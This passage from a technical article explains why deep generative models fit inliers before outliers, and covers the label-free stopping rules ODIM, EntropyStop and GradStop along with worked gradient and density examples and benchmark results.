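The paper's experiments are more convincing. At each training step, Wang and colleagues projected the gradient of the whole batch onto the gradient of each image, which measures how far the step goes in the direction that reduces that image's loss fastest. The inliers were the digit 3 in MNIST, bags in FashionMNIST and horses in CIFAR-10. The average projection was similar for inliers and outliers at the start, as the calculation implies, but became clearly higher for inliers as training continued. The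 priority given to inliers thus seems to develop once the network has begun to learn something they share.

The NeurIPS area chair and reviewers of the 2019 paper anticipated much of what followed. The area chair found it "quite obvious" that a group's gradient grows with its number of samples, and added that autoencoders would certainly prioritise inliers in a similar way. One reviewer asked what happens later in training, and expected each inlier's gradient to become very small, after which a large enough network would fit the outliers too.

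Recognising rotations works as a training task for images, but a row in a table of purchases cannot be rotated. *DATE* (2021) extended self-supervised detection to text and cited inlier priority as a reason it works on unlabelled data. Kim and colleagues thought it was hard to find suitable made-up labels for tables and sequences. A generative model avoids this problem because it needs no labels, and its loss can serve as the outlier score.

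### The observation on Cardio

Kim and colleagues illustrated their finding with Cardio, a medical table from ADBench with 21 features and 1,831 rows, 176 of which (9.6%) are outliers. They rescaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and trained a VAE on the whole table. The encoder and decoder had 50 units in each hidden layer, and the latent vector had five dimensions.

Kim and colleagues plotted the per-sample losses of the inliers and the outliers after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 500 updates, where an update is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of data. Over the first four plots the two groups moved apart, with the outliers at higher loss. After 500 updates they overlapped so much that the loss could hardly be used to tell them apart. When a deep generative model trains on data that include outliers, the loss of the inliers falls before that of the outliers, which Kim and colleagues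 named the inlier-memorisation effect.

The window is short. With batches of 128 rows, the size Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments, one pass through Cardio takes about 14 updates, so 40 updates are fewer than three passes and 500 are about 35. On larger datasets, the effect often appears within the first pass.

To check that the effect was not specific to VAEs, they trained a Glow on FashionMNIST and plotted its exact negative log-likelihoods after 10, 20, 30 and 40 updates. The inliers again separated from the outliers, but the plots stop at 40 updates, so they don't show whether the later overlap also occurs in a flow.

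For the later stage, Kim and colleagues also applied the 2018 likelihood test, with Glow, to mixed sets made from MNIST and FashionMNIST, treating each of the ten classes in turn as the inliers. On FashionMNIST the AUROC ranged from 0.059 to 0.645 and averaged 0.39. On MNIST the ten values average 0.49, although the paper gives their average as 0.387. If the likelihoods of inliers and outliers merely overlapped, the AUROC would be about 0.5, so overlap does not explain the lowest values. The paper does not explain them either.

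*Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) describes the order of the losses differently. It defines inlier priority as an average inlier loss that stays below the average outlier loss throughout training. This is compatible with the Cardio plots, since two groups can overlap heavily and still have different averages. Finding individual outliers, however, depends on how much the two groups overlap.

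### Adding up the gradients

Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to density. Inliers lie close together and outliers are scattered, so lowering the loss in a crowded region reduces the overall loss more. Inliers have this advantage only if a single change to the weights improves many of them at once. Their larger number is not enough on its own, because lowering the loss of any one point by 1, whether inlier or outlier, reduces the average over 1,000 points by 0.001.

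Let $g_i$ be the gradient of point $i$'s loss with respect to the weights. Training moves the weights a small distance against the sum $G=\sum_j g_j$. If the step is $-\eta G$, with $\eta$ a small number, the loss of point $i$ changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_i\cdot G = -\eta\sum_j g_i\cdot g_j .$$

A point's loss therefore falls quickly if its gradient points the same way as the gradients of many other points.

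Suppose a log contains 950 honest purchases and 50 frauds. The honest purchases resemble one another, so their gradients point in the same direction, and each has size 1. The frauds' gradients have size 3, because the model fits frauds worse, but they point in random directions because the frauds are all different. The 950 aligned gradients add up to a vector of length 950. Random directions mostly cancel, and the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, so the frauds' gradients add up to about $3\sqrt{50}\approx 21$.

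For an honest purchase, $g_i\cdot G$ is about 950. For a fraud it averages about $3\times 3=9$, all from the fraud's own gradient. The first step therefore lowers an honest purchase's loss about a hundred times as much as a fraud's, although the fraud's gradient is three times as large.

The result depends on the directions of the gradients. Suppose instead that the honest purchases are varied enough that their gradients point in random directions, while one gang commits all the frauds with the same script, so their gradients are identical. The honest gradients then add up to a length of only about $\sqrt{950}\approx 31$, and the fraud gradients to $50\times 3=150$.

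| | Inliers' sum | Outliers' sum | Typical $g_i\cdot G$, inlier | Typical $g_i\cdot G$, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers aligned, outliers scattered | 950 | 21 | 950 | 9 |
| Inliers scattered, outliers identical | 31 | 150 | 1 | 450 |

In the second case the model fits the outliers first, although they make up only 5% of the data. Real data will usually fall somewhere between these two cases. If the honest purchases are alike and the frauds are alike, but the two groups' gradients are unrelated, the typical values are 950 for the honest purchases and 450 for the frauds, so the model still fits the inliers first, but by a much smaller margin.

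The sum also explains why the inliers' lead does not last, as the NeurIPS reviewer expected. As the model fits the inliers, their gradients shrink. In the first case, once the average inlier gradient has fallen from 1 to about 0.022, the inliers' sum is down to 21, the same as the outliers'. After that, the updates mainly improve the fit to the outliers, which the model still fits badly.

This example uses invented numbers, and real gradients change direction at every step. It still shows that the effect requires inliers' gradients to agree with one another more than outliers' gradients do.

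### A proposition about a linear VAE

Kim and colleagues also offer a mathematical result, Proposition 3.1, for a VAE without hidden layers. Its decoder produces $x = Wz+b$ plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$. Its encoder proposes $z = Ux+v$, also plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ and $v$, all of whose entries start as random numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The proposition concerns the gradient with respect to the decoder's weights, $\theta=(W,b)$, for a single data point $x$:

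$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta}\right\|_2^2=\Theta\big(\|x\|_1^4\big).$$

The average is over the random starting weights, and $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The symbol $\Theta$ means that, for large enough $\|x\|_1$, the left side lies between two fixed multiples of $\|x\|_1^4$.

The fourth power comes from the form of the derivative. For one entry of $W$,

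$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_{ij}}\log p(x|z)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\big(x_i-\mathbf{w}_i\cdot z-b_i\big)\,z_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is row $i$ of $W$. This is the reconstruction error in feature $i$ multiplied by the hidden value $z_j$. Since the encoder is linear, both factors grow in proportion to $x$, so their product grows as the square of $x$ and the squared gradient as the fourth power. Doubling every feature makes the gradient about four times as long. The paper's text describes the size of the gradient as proportional to the norm, which understates the growth.

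From this result, Kim and colleagues argue that when inliers and outliers have similar norms, their gradients have similar sizes, and the first updates then follow the inliers because there are more of them. The proposition supports only the claim about sizes. It gives the size of each point's gradient but not its direction, and the sum of the gradients depends on both. Suppose every point has a gradient of size 1, as equal norms would suggest. If the 950 inliers' gradients point in random directions and the 50 outliers' gradients are identical, the sums have sizes of about 31 and 50, so the outliers' sum is larger. If instead the inliers' gradients are identical and the outliers' point in random directions, the sizes are 950 and about 7.

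The proposition also applies only before the first update. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold afterwards and cite the Cardio plots as evidence that the tendency persists. The proposition therefore describes gradient sizes at random initialisation and does not prove any order of learning. In 2026, Kim and Kim addressed when the effect appears and how long it lasts.

### Scaling the features

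The proposition has a practical use in choosing how to scale the features. If a point's gradient grows with its norm, the scaling should not give outliers much larger norms than inliers. Kim and colleagues compared two standard methods. Min-max scaling subtracts a feature's minimum and divides by its range, so that all values run from 0 to 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Because most points are inliers, standardisation places the inliers near zero, where norms are small, and leaves the outliers far away.

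Proposition 3.4 in the same paper makes this precise. It assumes that inliers and outliers both have mean zero and that the outliers surround the inliers without overlapping them. The two groups then have the same average norm after min-max scaling, but the inliers have a smaller average norm after standardisation.

In discussing this result, Kim and colleagues state the reverse, that under standardisation the inliers have larger norms than the outliers. This must be a slip, because it contradicts the proposition and their own reasoning a few lines earlier. It also conflicts with their conclusion that standardisation biases the first updates towards the outliers, which by Proposition 3.1 requires the outliers to have the larger norms.

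An example with one feature shows the size of the effect. The inliers are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the outliers are at −3 or 3 with equal probability. Min-max scaling moves the inliers to between 1/3 and 2/3 and the outliers to 0 or 1, so both groups average 0.5, which matches the proposition. If 5% of the points are outliers, standardisation divides every value by 0.88, and the average absolute value is then 0.57 for the inliers and 3.4 for the outliers.

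The gradients still differ when the average norms are equal, because Proposition 3.1 involves the fourth power of the norm. After min-max scaling, the average fourth power is 0.077 for the inliers and 0.5 for the outliers, a ratio of 6.5, compared with 405 after standardisation. Min-max scaling therefore removes most of the imbalance in this example, but not all of it.

Kim and colleagues ran their detection method on 30 tables with both kinds of scaling and measured a modest benefit from min-max scaling. Its average AUROC was 0.790 against 0.760, and it did better on 17 tables. The gain was large on some, such as Vowels (0.896 against 0.596) and Pima (0.718 against 0.452).

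On Cardio, the dataset used to introduce the effect, standardisation gave a higher AUROC than min-max scaling (0.948 against 0.862), the opposite of what the norm argument implies. This may be because standardised outliers are far from the centre, so a barely trained model that reconstructs everything near the centre already gives them a high loss. A good score early in training may then partly reflect distance from the average point, which requires very little learning. Kim and colleagues left open whether min-max scaling was the best choice.

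### Why longer training erases the signal

The shrinking gradients explain why a model eventually turns to the outliers. Whether it can give them a high density without spoiling its fit to the inliers depends on how flexible it is. A kernel density estimate, an older and simpler method, shows how this works. It places a small Gaussian bump on each of the $n$ training points and averages the bumps:

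$$\hat p_h(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $h$ is the width of each bump. A large $h$ gives a smooth density and a small $h$ a spiky one.

In this example, the training set has 1,000 inliers drawn from a standard normal distribution and one outlier at 10. A training point near 0 has about 80 other points within 0.1 of it. With $h=0.1$, their bumps overlap to give a density of about 0.40, close to the true value. The only bump near the outlier is its own, with height $0.399/(0.1\times 1001)\approx 0.0040$, so the density at the inlier is about 100 times the density at the outlier.

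With $h=0.001$, each bump is 100 times narrower and 100 times taller. The outlier's own bump gives it a density of 0.40. An inlier near 0 gets the same 0.40 from its own bump and, on average, another 0.40 from its neighbours. The ratio of inlier density to outlier density falls to about 2, and it is 1 for an inlier with no neighbour within a few thousandths.

| Bandwidth | Density at a central inlier | Density at the outlier | Ratio | Loss of the inlier | Loss of the outlier |
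|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.0040 | 100 | 0.91 | 5.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

Both losses fall when the bandwidth shrinks, but the outlier's falls much further, and the gap between them narrows from 4.6 to 0.7. If the bandwidth were chosen by training loss alone, it would keep shrinking, because the density at every training point grows without limit as the bandwidth approaches zero. Maximum likelihood training similarly pushes a flexible model to place some density on each training point, however isolated.

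The comparison with a kernel density estimate is only an analogy, because a neural network has no bandwidth and its weights are shared among all the points. Early in training, the model resembles an estimate with wide bumps because it has learned only broad features of the data. A fully trained model can resemble one with narrow bumps, where each outlier gets most of its density from its own bump.

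### Leaving a point out

Removing a point from the training data and recomputing its density tests for self-support. In the kernel example, the outlier's density drops to practically zero at either bandwidth. A central inlier's density hardly changes at $h=0.1$, where its own bump supplies about 1% of the total, but falls by about half on average at $h=0.001$. Comparing the densities with and without the point therefore separates inliers from outliers even where the density alone no longer does.

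van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, turned this comparison into a measure for neural networks, two years before Kim and colleagues named their effect. For a training set $\mathcal{D}$ and a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$, the memorisation score of point $x_i$ is

$$M_i=\log P_{\mathcal{A}}(x_i\,|\,\mathcal{D})-\log P_{\mathcal{A}}(x_i\,|\,\mathcal{D}\setminus\{x_i\}),$$

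where $P_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the density averaged over repeated training runs. A score of 0 means that the point's presence made no difference, and a score of 10 means that it multiplied the density there by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Retraining once for every point would take far too long, so van den Burg and Williams split the data into ten parts and trained ten models, leaving a different part out of each. They did this ten times with new splits, so each point was in the training data of 90 models and left out for the other ten. They then compared the average over the 90 models with the average over the ten.

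A VAE can assign an ordinary likelihood to an unusual image if it was trained on that image. When one MNIST image was left out of the training data, its log-probability was about −178, which made it a far outlier. When it was included, its log-probability was about −97, roughly the average for other images of the same digit. The difference of 81 nats is a factor of about $10^{35}$ in probability. Ranking images by their likelihood under the model trained on this image would have placed it among the ordinary ones.

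The pattern also appeared on a larger scale, in a VAE trained on 162,770 CelebA faces. Van den Burg and Williams called the 5% of images with the highest memorisation scores highly memorised. More than half of these had log-probabilities within the central 90% of the whole collection. Images with low probability were still more likely to be highly memorised, but many highly memorised images had typical log-probabilities only because the model had trained on them.

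Images with high memorisation scores do not always look odd to people. In a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, some highly memorised pictures looked strange, and others looked much like pictures with low scores. The score measures how much the model depends on one example, so an ordinary picture can score high if it lies in a sparsely covered part of the data.

"Memorise" means different things in the two papers. For Kim and colleagues, a model memorises a point when its loss on that point becomes low. For van den Burg and Williams, it does so only if the density it assigns to the point depends on having trained on that point. In the second sense, the model in the early stage of the Cardio experiment has probably memorised few of the inliers. Most of them have low loss because the training data contains similar rows, so removing one would change little. The model has to memorise the outliers later,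 one at a time.

The usual rule of stopping training when the loss on held-out data stops improving or drifts away from the training loss can miss the point at which outliers start to look like inliers. In a VAE trained on MNIST with the larger of two learning rates, the highest memorisation scores were already large before any gap opened between the two losses. With the smaller learning rate no gap appeared, yet the digit described above went from far outlier to typical image. Outlier detection therefore needs a different stopping signal, and Kim and colleagues proposed one with their method, ODIM.

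### Why this does not explain SVHN

Self-support cannot explain the reversals of 2018, because those models trained on clean sets. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had no SVHN images in its training set, so it had no density peaks around them to sharpen. A kernel estimate gives almost no density to a point far from all the training data, at any bandwidth. The Glow's high density at SVHN therefore needs a different explanation, such as pixel prediction.

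The two failures also differ in their timing. Stopping early recovers the signal on Cardio, but the Glow of 2018 favoured SVHN throughout training.

Both failures could in principle affect the same dataset. If a few images of house numbers were mixed into a collection of varied photographs, a model of raw pixels might assign them higher likelihood from the first updates because they are smooth, and stopping early would not help. Kim and colleagues' image benchmarks used feature vectors from a pretrained vision network instead of pixels, so those results do not show whether a pixel model would fit the inliers first in such a collection.

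## 2023–2024: Deciding when to stop training

Low likelihood identifies outliers only for a short period of training, so the card issuer has to stop at the right time. The issuer cannot compute an AUROC without labels, and the training loss doesn't show when to stop because it keeps falling while the losses of honest and fraudulent purchases merge. Methods from 2023 and 2024 decide when to stop using the losses of individual rows or their gradients, neither of which requires labels.

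### No fixed number of updates suits every case

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GradStop*, trained an autoencoder on Shuttle, an ADBench table with 49,097 rows, of which 7.15% are outliers. The loss fell throughout, but the AUROC fluctuated and tended to decline. Removing the outliers from the training set, which requires labels, eliminated the decline. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EntropyStop*, ran the same comparison on two datasets. The AUROC rose steadily and then levelled off on the clean sets, but on the mixed sets it swung up and down without corresponding swings in the loss.

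The best time to stop also depends on the model. On Vowels, a table with 1,456 rows and 50 outliers, Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder kept getting better at detecting outliers as training went on, while DeepSVDD got worse from the start. DeepSVDD trains a network to map the data points into as small a sphere as possible, and a point's distance from the centre is its outlier score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that outliers strongly influence the training of such a model because they lie far from the centre, which partly offsets the inliers' advantage in numbers.

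### ODIM's stopping rule

Kim and colleagues based their method, ODIM, on the observation that the losses of inliers and outliers in the Cardio dataset each looked roughly Gaussian early in training. If the two groups are well separated, the loss histogram should have two humps, and these should be furthest apart when the inlier-memorisation effect is strongest.

1. Rescale every feature to between 0 and 1.
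2. Train an IWAE with 50 latent samples per data point, on batches of 128 rows and with a learning rate of 0.0005. The encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers.
3. After every 10 updates, rescale the losses of the current batch to between 0 and 1 and fit a mixture of two Gaussians to them.
4. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians. If it is the largest so far, save the model.
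5. Stop after 10 checks in a row without a new largest distance, which means 100 further updates, and go back to the saved model.
6. Do all this with 10 models that start from different random weights, and average their losses. The rows with the highest averages are the likeliest outliers.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. For two Gaussians on a line, the usual version is

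$$W=\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. If the humps have means of 0.2 and 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15, the distance is 0.50. If longer training moves them to 0.3 and 0.4, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.12, it falls to 0.10. On Cardio, Kim and colleagues recorded the distance and the AUROC at every tenth update up to 500, and the two tended to be high together.

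Kim and colleagues tested the settings on eight tabular datasets. The average AUROC was 0.673 with one latent sample, which makes the IWAE an ordinary VAE, and 0.861 with 50. Using more than 50 samples barely improved it. They attribute the gain to a bound closer to the true log-likelihood, which shows the effect more clearly. This is consistent with the fact that a VAE's loss also contains the encoder's error, which varies from row to row. Stopping after one check without improvement gave 0.636, compared with 0.860 for ten checks. Averaging over several models mattered less, with 0.835 for one model and 0.864 for five or ten.

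Kim and colleagues chose the IWAE over Glow because ODIM detected outliers less well with Glow.

### ODIM's results

Kim and colleagues tested ODIM on all 57 ADBench datasets. On the 46 tabular datasets, its average AUROC was 0.757. The next best method in the main comparison was the one-class SVM, an older method that draws a boundary around most of the data, with 0.740. DTE, a 2023 method derived from diffusion models, reached 0.730, and DeepSVDD reached 0.543. Kim and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the paper that introduced DTE and did not rerun those methods.

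Their appendix also covers simpler methods, such as nearest-neighbour distance and the isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after few splits. The table compares these with ODIM. "PR" stands for the area under the precision-recall curve, which is lower than AUROC when outliers are rare.

| Data | Measure | ODIM | One-class SVM | DTE | Nearest neighbours | Isolation forest |
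|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 tables | PR | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.321 | 0.337 | 0.377 |
| 6 image sets | AUROC | 0.813 | 0.744 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.722 |
| 6 image sets | PR | 0.429 | 0.271 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| 5 text sets | AUROC | 0.659 | 0.566 | 0.598 | 0.596 | 0.557 |
| 5 text sets | PR | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.060 |

On the tabular datasets, the isolation forest and the minimum covariance determinant both beat ODIM by this second measure. The minimum covariance determinant, which scores 0.382, fits a single Gaussian to the most compact part of the data and is much older than deep learning.

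Results vary widely between tables. Nearest neighbours did better than ODIM on Vowels (0.951 against 0.823) and Letter (0.812 against 0.636), and worse on Shuttle (0.732 against 0.986). The gap was largest on Http, a log of network connections, where ODIM reached 0.995 and both nearest neighbours and DTE reached 0.051. The 2,211 outliers in Http probably lie so close together that each has many near neighbours. Http accounts for 0.021 of ODIM's 0.027 lead over DTE in average AUROC.

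The image results also depend on a few datasets. ODIM scored 0.922 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.659 for nearest neighbours, but it scored lower than nearest neighbours on MNIST, a corrupted version of MNIST, and SVHN. Without CIFAR-10, its average lead over nearest neighbours shrinks from 0.054 to 0.012. On the text sets, ODIM averaged 0.659. The best simple alternative was the local outlier factor, which compares a point's density with that of its neighbours and averaged 0.611. All of the methods scored close to chance on the Imdb film reviews.

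ODIM receives each image as 512 features from a pretrained vision network and each text as 768 features from the language model BERT or RoBERTa. It therefore benefits from the same outside knowledge as density models trained on representations.

ODIM is fast because the number of updates it needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset. The table gives running times in seconds for four of the eight datasets Kim and colleagues timed. WM-811K is a large collection of semiconductor wafer maps.

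| Dataset | ODIM | DeepSVDD | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 4.1 | 136.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Shuttle | 6.3 | 594.6 | 63.1 | 1.0 |
| Cover | 7.7 | 3,463.8 | 2,164.3 | 6.2 |
| WM-811K | 9.5 | 4,561.0 | 11,498.4 | 89.5 |

The isolation forest was faster than ODIM on seven of the eight, so the speed advantage is mainly over other neural networks.

### Likelihood scores for clean sets, some labels, and privacy

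Kim and colleagues left likelihood methods designed for clean training sets out of their main comparison because these did poorly on mixed sets, where a fully trained Glow's likelihood scored below chance on average. ODIM averaged an AUROC of 0.843 on the same MNIST sets and 0.905 on the FashionMNIST sets, and it beat Glow on all 20 classes. This test covered only the plain likelihood. Kim and colleagues also wanted to try the typicality test and a method from Le Lan and Dinh's paper, but found no usable code. Whether a typicality test or another corrected score would work on mixed sets remains open.

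Kim and colleagues improved detection by adding a term to the training loss that lowers the likelihood of labelled outliers. On six tables, the average AUROC rose from 0.885 without labels to 0.947 when 30% of the outliers were labelled, and PR rose from 0.647 to 0.871. An issuer with a file of confirmed frauds could use them as labelled outliers. Kim and colleagues suggest that such labels could also help to choose the update at which to stop training.

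Short training also suits sensitive data. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record, and each training update uses up part of a fixed privacy allowance. With the same allowance, ODIM averaged 0.710 on four tabular datasets, compared with 0.614 for DeepSVDD.

### The objection to the two-component rule

Cho and colleagues object that ODIM's rule often picks the wrong update, sometimes one at which the inlier-memorisation effect is absent. Their own method changes the training to widen the gap between inliers and outliers.

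In ODIM's own tests, larger distances seem to have gone with worse detection on two datasets, Cardio and Pendigits. A longer patience changes the result only if the rule finds a later update with a larger distance. On Cardio, the AUROC was 0.925 with a patience of two checks, 0.882 with ten and 0.879 with fifteen. On Pendigits, it fell from 0.954 with five checks to 0.934 with fifteen. Averaged over the eight tables, a longer patience still helped, so the rule is right more often than wrong.

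Two features of the rule make such errors likely. The distance depends on the means and standard deviations of the two Gaussians but not on how many points each one represents. After the rescaling, a single extreme loss in a batch is at 1 while the rest may be close to 0, and a Gaussian fitted to that one point gives a very large distance.

The rule also uses only the 128 losses in a batch. In Fraud, the ADBench table of card purchases, 0.17% of the rows are fraudulent, so about 80% of batches contain no fraud. In those batches, the two Gaussians describe two kinds of legitimate purchase, or just the shape of the losses on legitimate purchases. ODIM still reached 0.944 on this table. Stopping at a badly chosen update does little harm when detection works throughout the early stage.

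### EntropyStop and the entropy of the losses

Huang and colleagues' rule does not assume that the losses form two humps. It measures how unevenly the total loss is spread over the rows. If $v_i$ is the loss of row $i$, its share of the total is $u_i=v_i/\sum_j v_j$, and the loss entropy is

$$H_L=-\sum_i u_i\log u_i .$$

The entropy is highest when all rows have the same loss and falls when a few rows account for much of the total. Suppose nine inliers and one outlier all start with a loss of 1. Each has a share of 0.1, and the entropy is $\log 10$, or 2.30. Training then lowers the inliers' losses to 0.2 and the outlier's to 0.8. The outlier's share rises to 0.31, and the entropy falls to 2.14. Once the outlier's loss also reaches 0.2, the shares are equal again and the entropy returns to 2.30. The entropy is lowest when the separation is greatest, and finding that point requires no outlier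 labels. Halving every loss would leave the entropy unchanged, so it changes only when some losses fall proportionally faster than others.

This relies on outliers being scarce and having the higher average loss. It also requires positive losses, but a negative log-likelihood can be below zero. For such cases, *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping*, the 2023 preprint of the work, suggests squaring the losses. That would reverse the order of negative losses, since −3 becomes 9 and −1 becomes 1.

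Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem. If the inliers have the lower average loss and the AUROC rises in a training step, then the loss entropy is more likely to fall than to rise. The proof considers two rows drawn at random and asks how often the row whose loss falls less is also the row with the larger loss. When that happens, large losses gain a larger share and the entropy tends to fall. Let $\alpha$ be the share of outliers, $A$ the AUROC, and $p$ the probability that a random outlier's loss falls less than a random inlier's. Under the proof's assumptions, the answer is

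$$\tfrac12\alpha^2+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[Ap+(1-A)(1-p)\big].$$

This exceeds one half whenever $A$ and $p$ do, but often only slightly. With 5% outliers, an AUROC of 0.8 and $p=0.7$, it is 0.511, because about 90% of the pairs consist of two inliers, to which the proof assigns a probability of one half. The proof also assumes, without deriving it, that a rising AUROC means $p$ is above one half, and it doesn't fully justify the step from pairs of rows to the whole sum. The theorem makes a link between entropy and detection plausible, but evidence that the link is useful has to come from experiments.

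### The EntropyStop algorithm

Before training, the algorithm draws 1,024 rows at random. After every update, it computes the entropy on these same rows, with any random components of the network switched off. If it drew a fresh sample each time, the entropy would change with the choice of rows as well as with the model.

A lower entropy does not automatically count as a new best. Let $e_{\text{best}}$ be the lowest accepted value so far, $e_{\text{new}}$ the current value, and $G$ the sum of all upward and downward movements in between. The algorithm accepts the new value only if

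$$\frac{e_{\text{best}}-e_{\text{new}}}{G}>R_{\text{down}},$$

with $R_{\text{down}}=0.1$ in the main experiments. If the entropy moves from 6.90 up to 6.93 and then down to 6.89, the net fall is 0.01 and the total movement 0.07. The ratio is 0.14, and the algorithm accepts. If it goes from 6.90 up to 6.99 and down to 6.895, the ratio is 0.027, and the algorithm treats the dip as noise. Training ends after 100 updates without an accepted value, and the model returns to its best weights.

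Too high a learning rate makes the entropy curve jagged. Huang and colleagues suggest starting with a high rate to see roughly where the curve turns, then lowering it until the curve is smooth, which can be done without labels.

Huang and colleagues applied the rule to an autoencoder with one hidden layer of 64 units, on ODIM's 46 tables plus a table of MNIST features. They compared the rule with training for the full 250 epochs and with two ensembles, RandNet and ROBOD, which average many autoencoders. Average precision is similar to the area under the precision-recall curve.

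| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean average precision | Training time relative to the plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.741 | 0.299 | 1 |
| Autoencoder with EntropyStop | 0.768 | 0.364 | 0.08 |
| RandNet | 0.728 | 0.358 | 23 |
| ROBOD | 0.736 | 0.360 | 3.5 |

The gains in AUROC are statistically significant against all three competing methods, but the lead in average precision over the two ensembles is not. On some large tables, training stopped before the model had seen every row once. Results again vary by dataset. Early stopping raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.949 on Cardio, but lowered it from 0.754 to 0.667 on Magic.gamma and from 0.801 to 0.726 on Donors.

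Huang and colleagues also computed the results of a perfect stopping rule by using the labels to pick the best of 300 updates on every table. For DeepSVDD, the last update averaged 0.637, EntropyStop's choice 0.679 and the best update 0.747. For RDP, which trains a network to predict random distances between data points, the figures were 0.735, 0.754 and 0.798. EntropyStop achieved between 30% and 40% of the possible gain.

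### Stopping time as a hidden setting

The results of neural outlier detectors are known to change greatly with their settings, and the preprint argues that the choice of stopping time explains much of this sensitivity. Its experiments used autoencoders trained on three tabular datasets with 64 combinations of settings such as depth, learning rate and dropout. The table gives the mean AUROC ± standard deviation over the combinations.

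| Table | Full training | EntropyStop |
|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.878 ± 0.123 | 0.944 ± 0.009 |
| Letter | 0.799 ± 0.091 | 0.838 ± 0.032 |
| Vowels | 0.824 ± 0.101 | 0.902 ± 0.033 |

Different settings make a model learn at different speeds, so training for a fixed number of epochs stops the model at a different stage for each setting. For someone without labels, the smaller spread across settings may matter more than the higher mean, because an unlucky choice does less harm. On MNIST digits, stopping early hardly changed an autoencoder's AUROC but cut training time by more than 95%.

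The preprint also tested three kinds of artificial outlier on 19 tables. Stopping early helped significantly with outliers that formed a tight cluster and with outliers scattered over the whole space. It did not help with local outliers, which lie just outside a dense group of inliers. With 10% local outliers, the AUROC was 0.891 after full training and 0.901 with EntropyStop, which was not a significant difference. With 40%, EntropyStop lowered it from 0.910 to 0.900. The gradients of local outliers resemble those of the inliers next to them, so training fits both at about the same time, leaving no gap that a stopping rule could use.

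According to the preprint, the rule also cannot be used on a pretrained network. Such a network has already learned a good deal when the measurements begin, which may distort the entropy curve.

### Where the entropy misleads

Huang and colleagues measured how closely the entropy follows detection by training an autoencoder for 500 updates on each of the 47 tables and correlating the entropy curve with the AUROC curve. A correlation near −1 is ideal. The correlation was strongly negative on just over half the tables and weak or positive on the rest, including +0.92 on Campaign, +0.83 on ALOI and +0.59 on Pendigits.

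On Campaign, the stopping point makes little difference, because the AUROC stayed between 0.732 and 0.752 throughout training. Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of most of the other hard tables to "pseudo inliers", rows labelled as inliers that have a higher loss than the average outlier. In ALOI, there were always more than 13 pseudo inliers for each labelled outlier, and they made up about 40% of the table. In Yeast, about a third of the rows are labelled outliers and roughly as many are pseudo inliers, which leaves too few ordinary rows for the model to learn from.

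Huang and colleagues suggest that the labels in such tables may cover only one kind of outlier, or that the rows the model treats as outliers may not match the labels. Pseudo inliers are defined by the model's own losses, so their presence does not show which explanation is right, and a model that scores the rows badly also produces many of them. Whatever the cause, the card issuer may see the entropy curve fall and rise as it should, with no sign that the model is getting better at finding unusual but honest purchases.

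### GradStop's likely inliers and outliers

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on EntropyStop, thought the entropy of the losses was too loosely connected to the reason models learn inliers first, so their rule uses the gradients directly. They used the labels in Cover, a table in which 0.96% of the rows are outliers, to track the gradients of inliers and outliers separately. The average outlier had a larger gradient than the average inlier throughout training. At first, though, the inliers' gradients had a much larger sum than the outliers', as the argument about aligned gradients predicts.

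The rule uses the difference in size between individual rows' gradients as a substitute for labels. It computes the gradient of every row in a sample of 400, then treats the 20 rows with the longest gradients as likely outliers and the 20 with the shortest as likely inliers. A sample of 400 rows from Cover contains only about four outliers, so at least 16 of the 20 likely outliers are inliers. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the two sets resemble outliers and inliers as groups.

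They then compute two quantities. The cohesion of a set of gradients $g_1,\dots,g_k$ is the length of their sum divided by the sum of their lengths:

$$C=\frac{\left\|\sum_i g_i\right\|}{\sum_i\|g_i\|}.$$

It is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. Twenty gradients of equal length in random directions give about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22. The divergence is the angle between the summed gradient of the likely inliers and that of the likely outliers.

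During training, the rule subtracts the cohesion of the likely outliers from that of the likely inliers. Training continues if the difference is above 0.05 or still rising, because the inliers are then more cohesive than the outliers. It also continues if the difference is between −0.01 and 0.01, which is too small to judge and is common at the start of training. If none of these conditions holds for 20 epochs, training stops and the model returns to the last good weights.

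The rule also uses the divergence to decide whether to keep any of the training. If the angle averages more than 90 degrees over the first 20 epochs, it discards the training and uses the network with its random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues reason that the untrained network in this case already separates the two groups through its structure, and that training could only make the separation worse.

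### GradStop's Theorem 4.1

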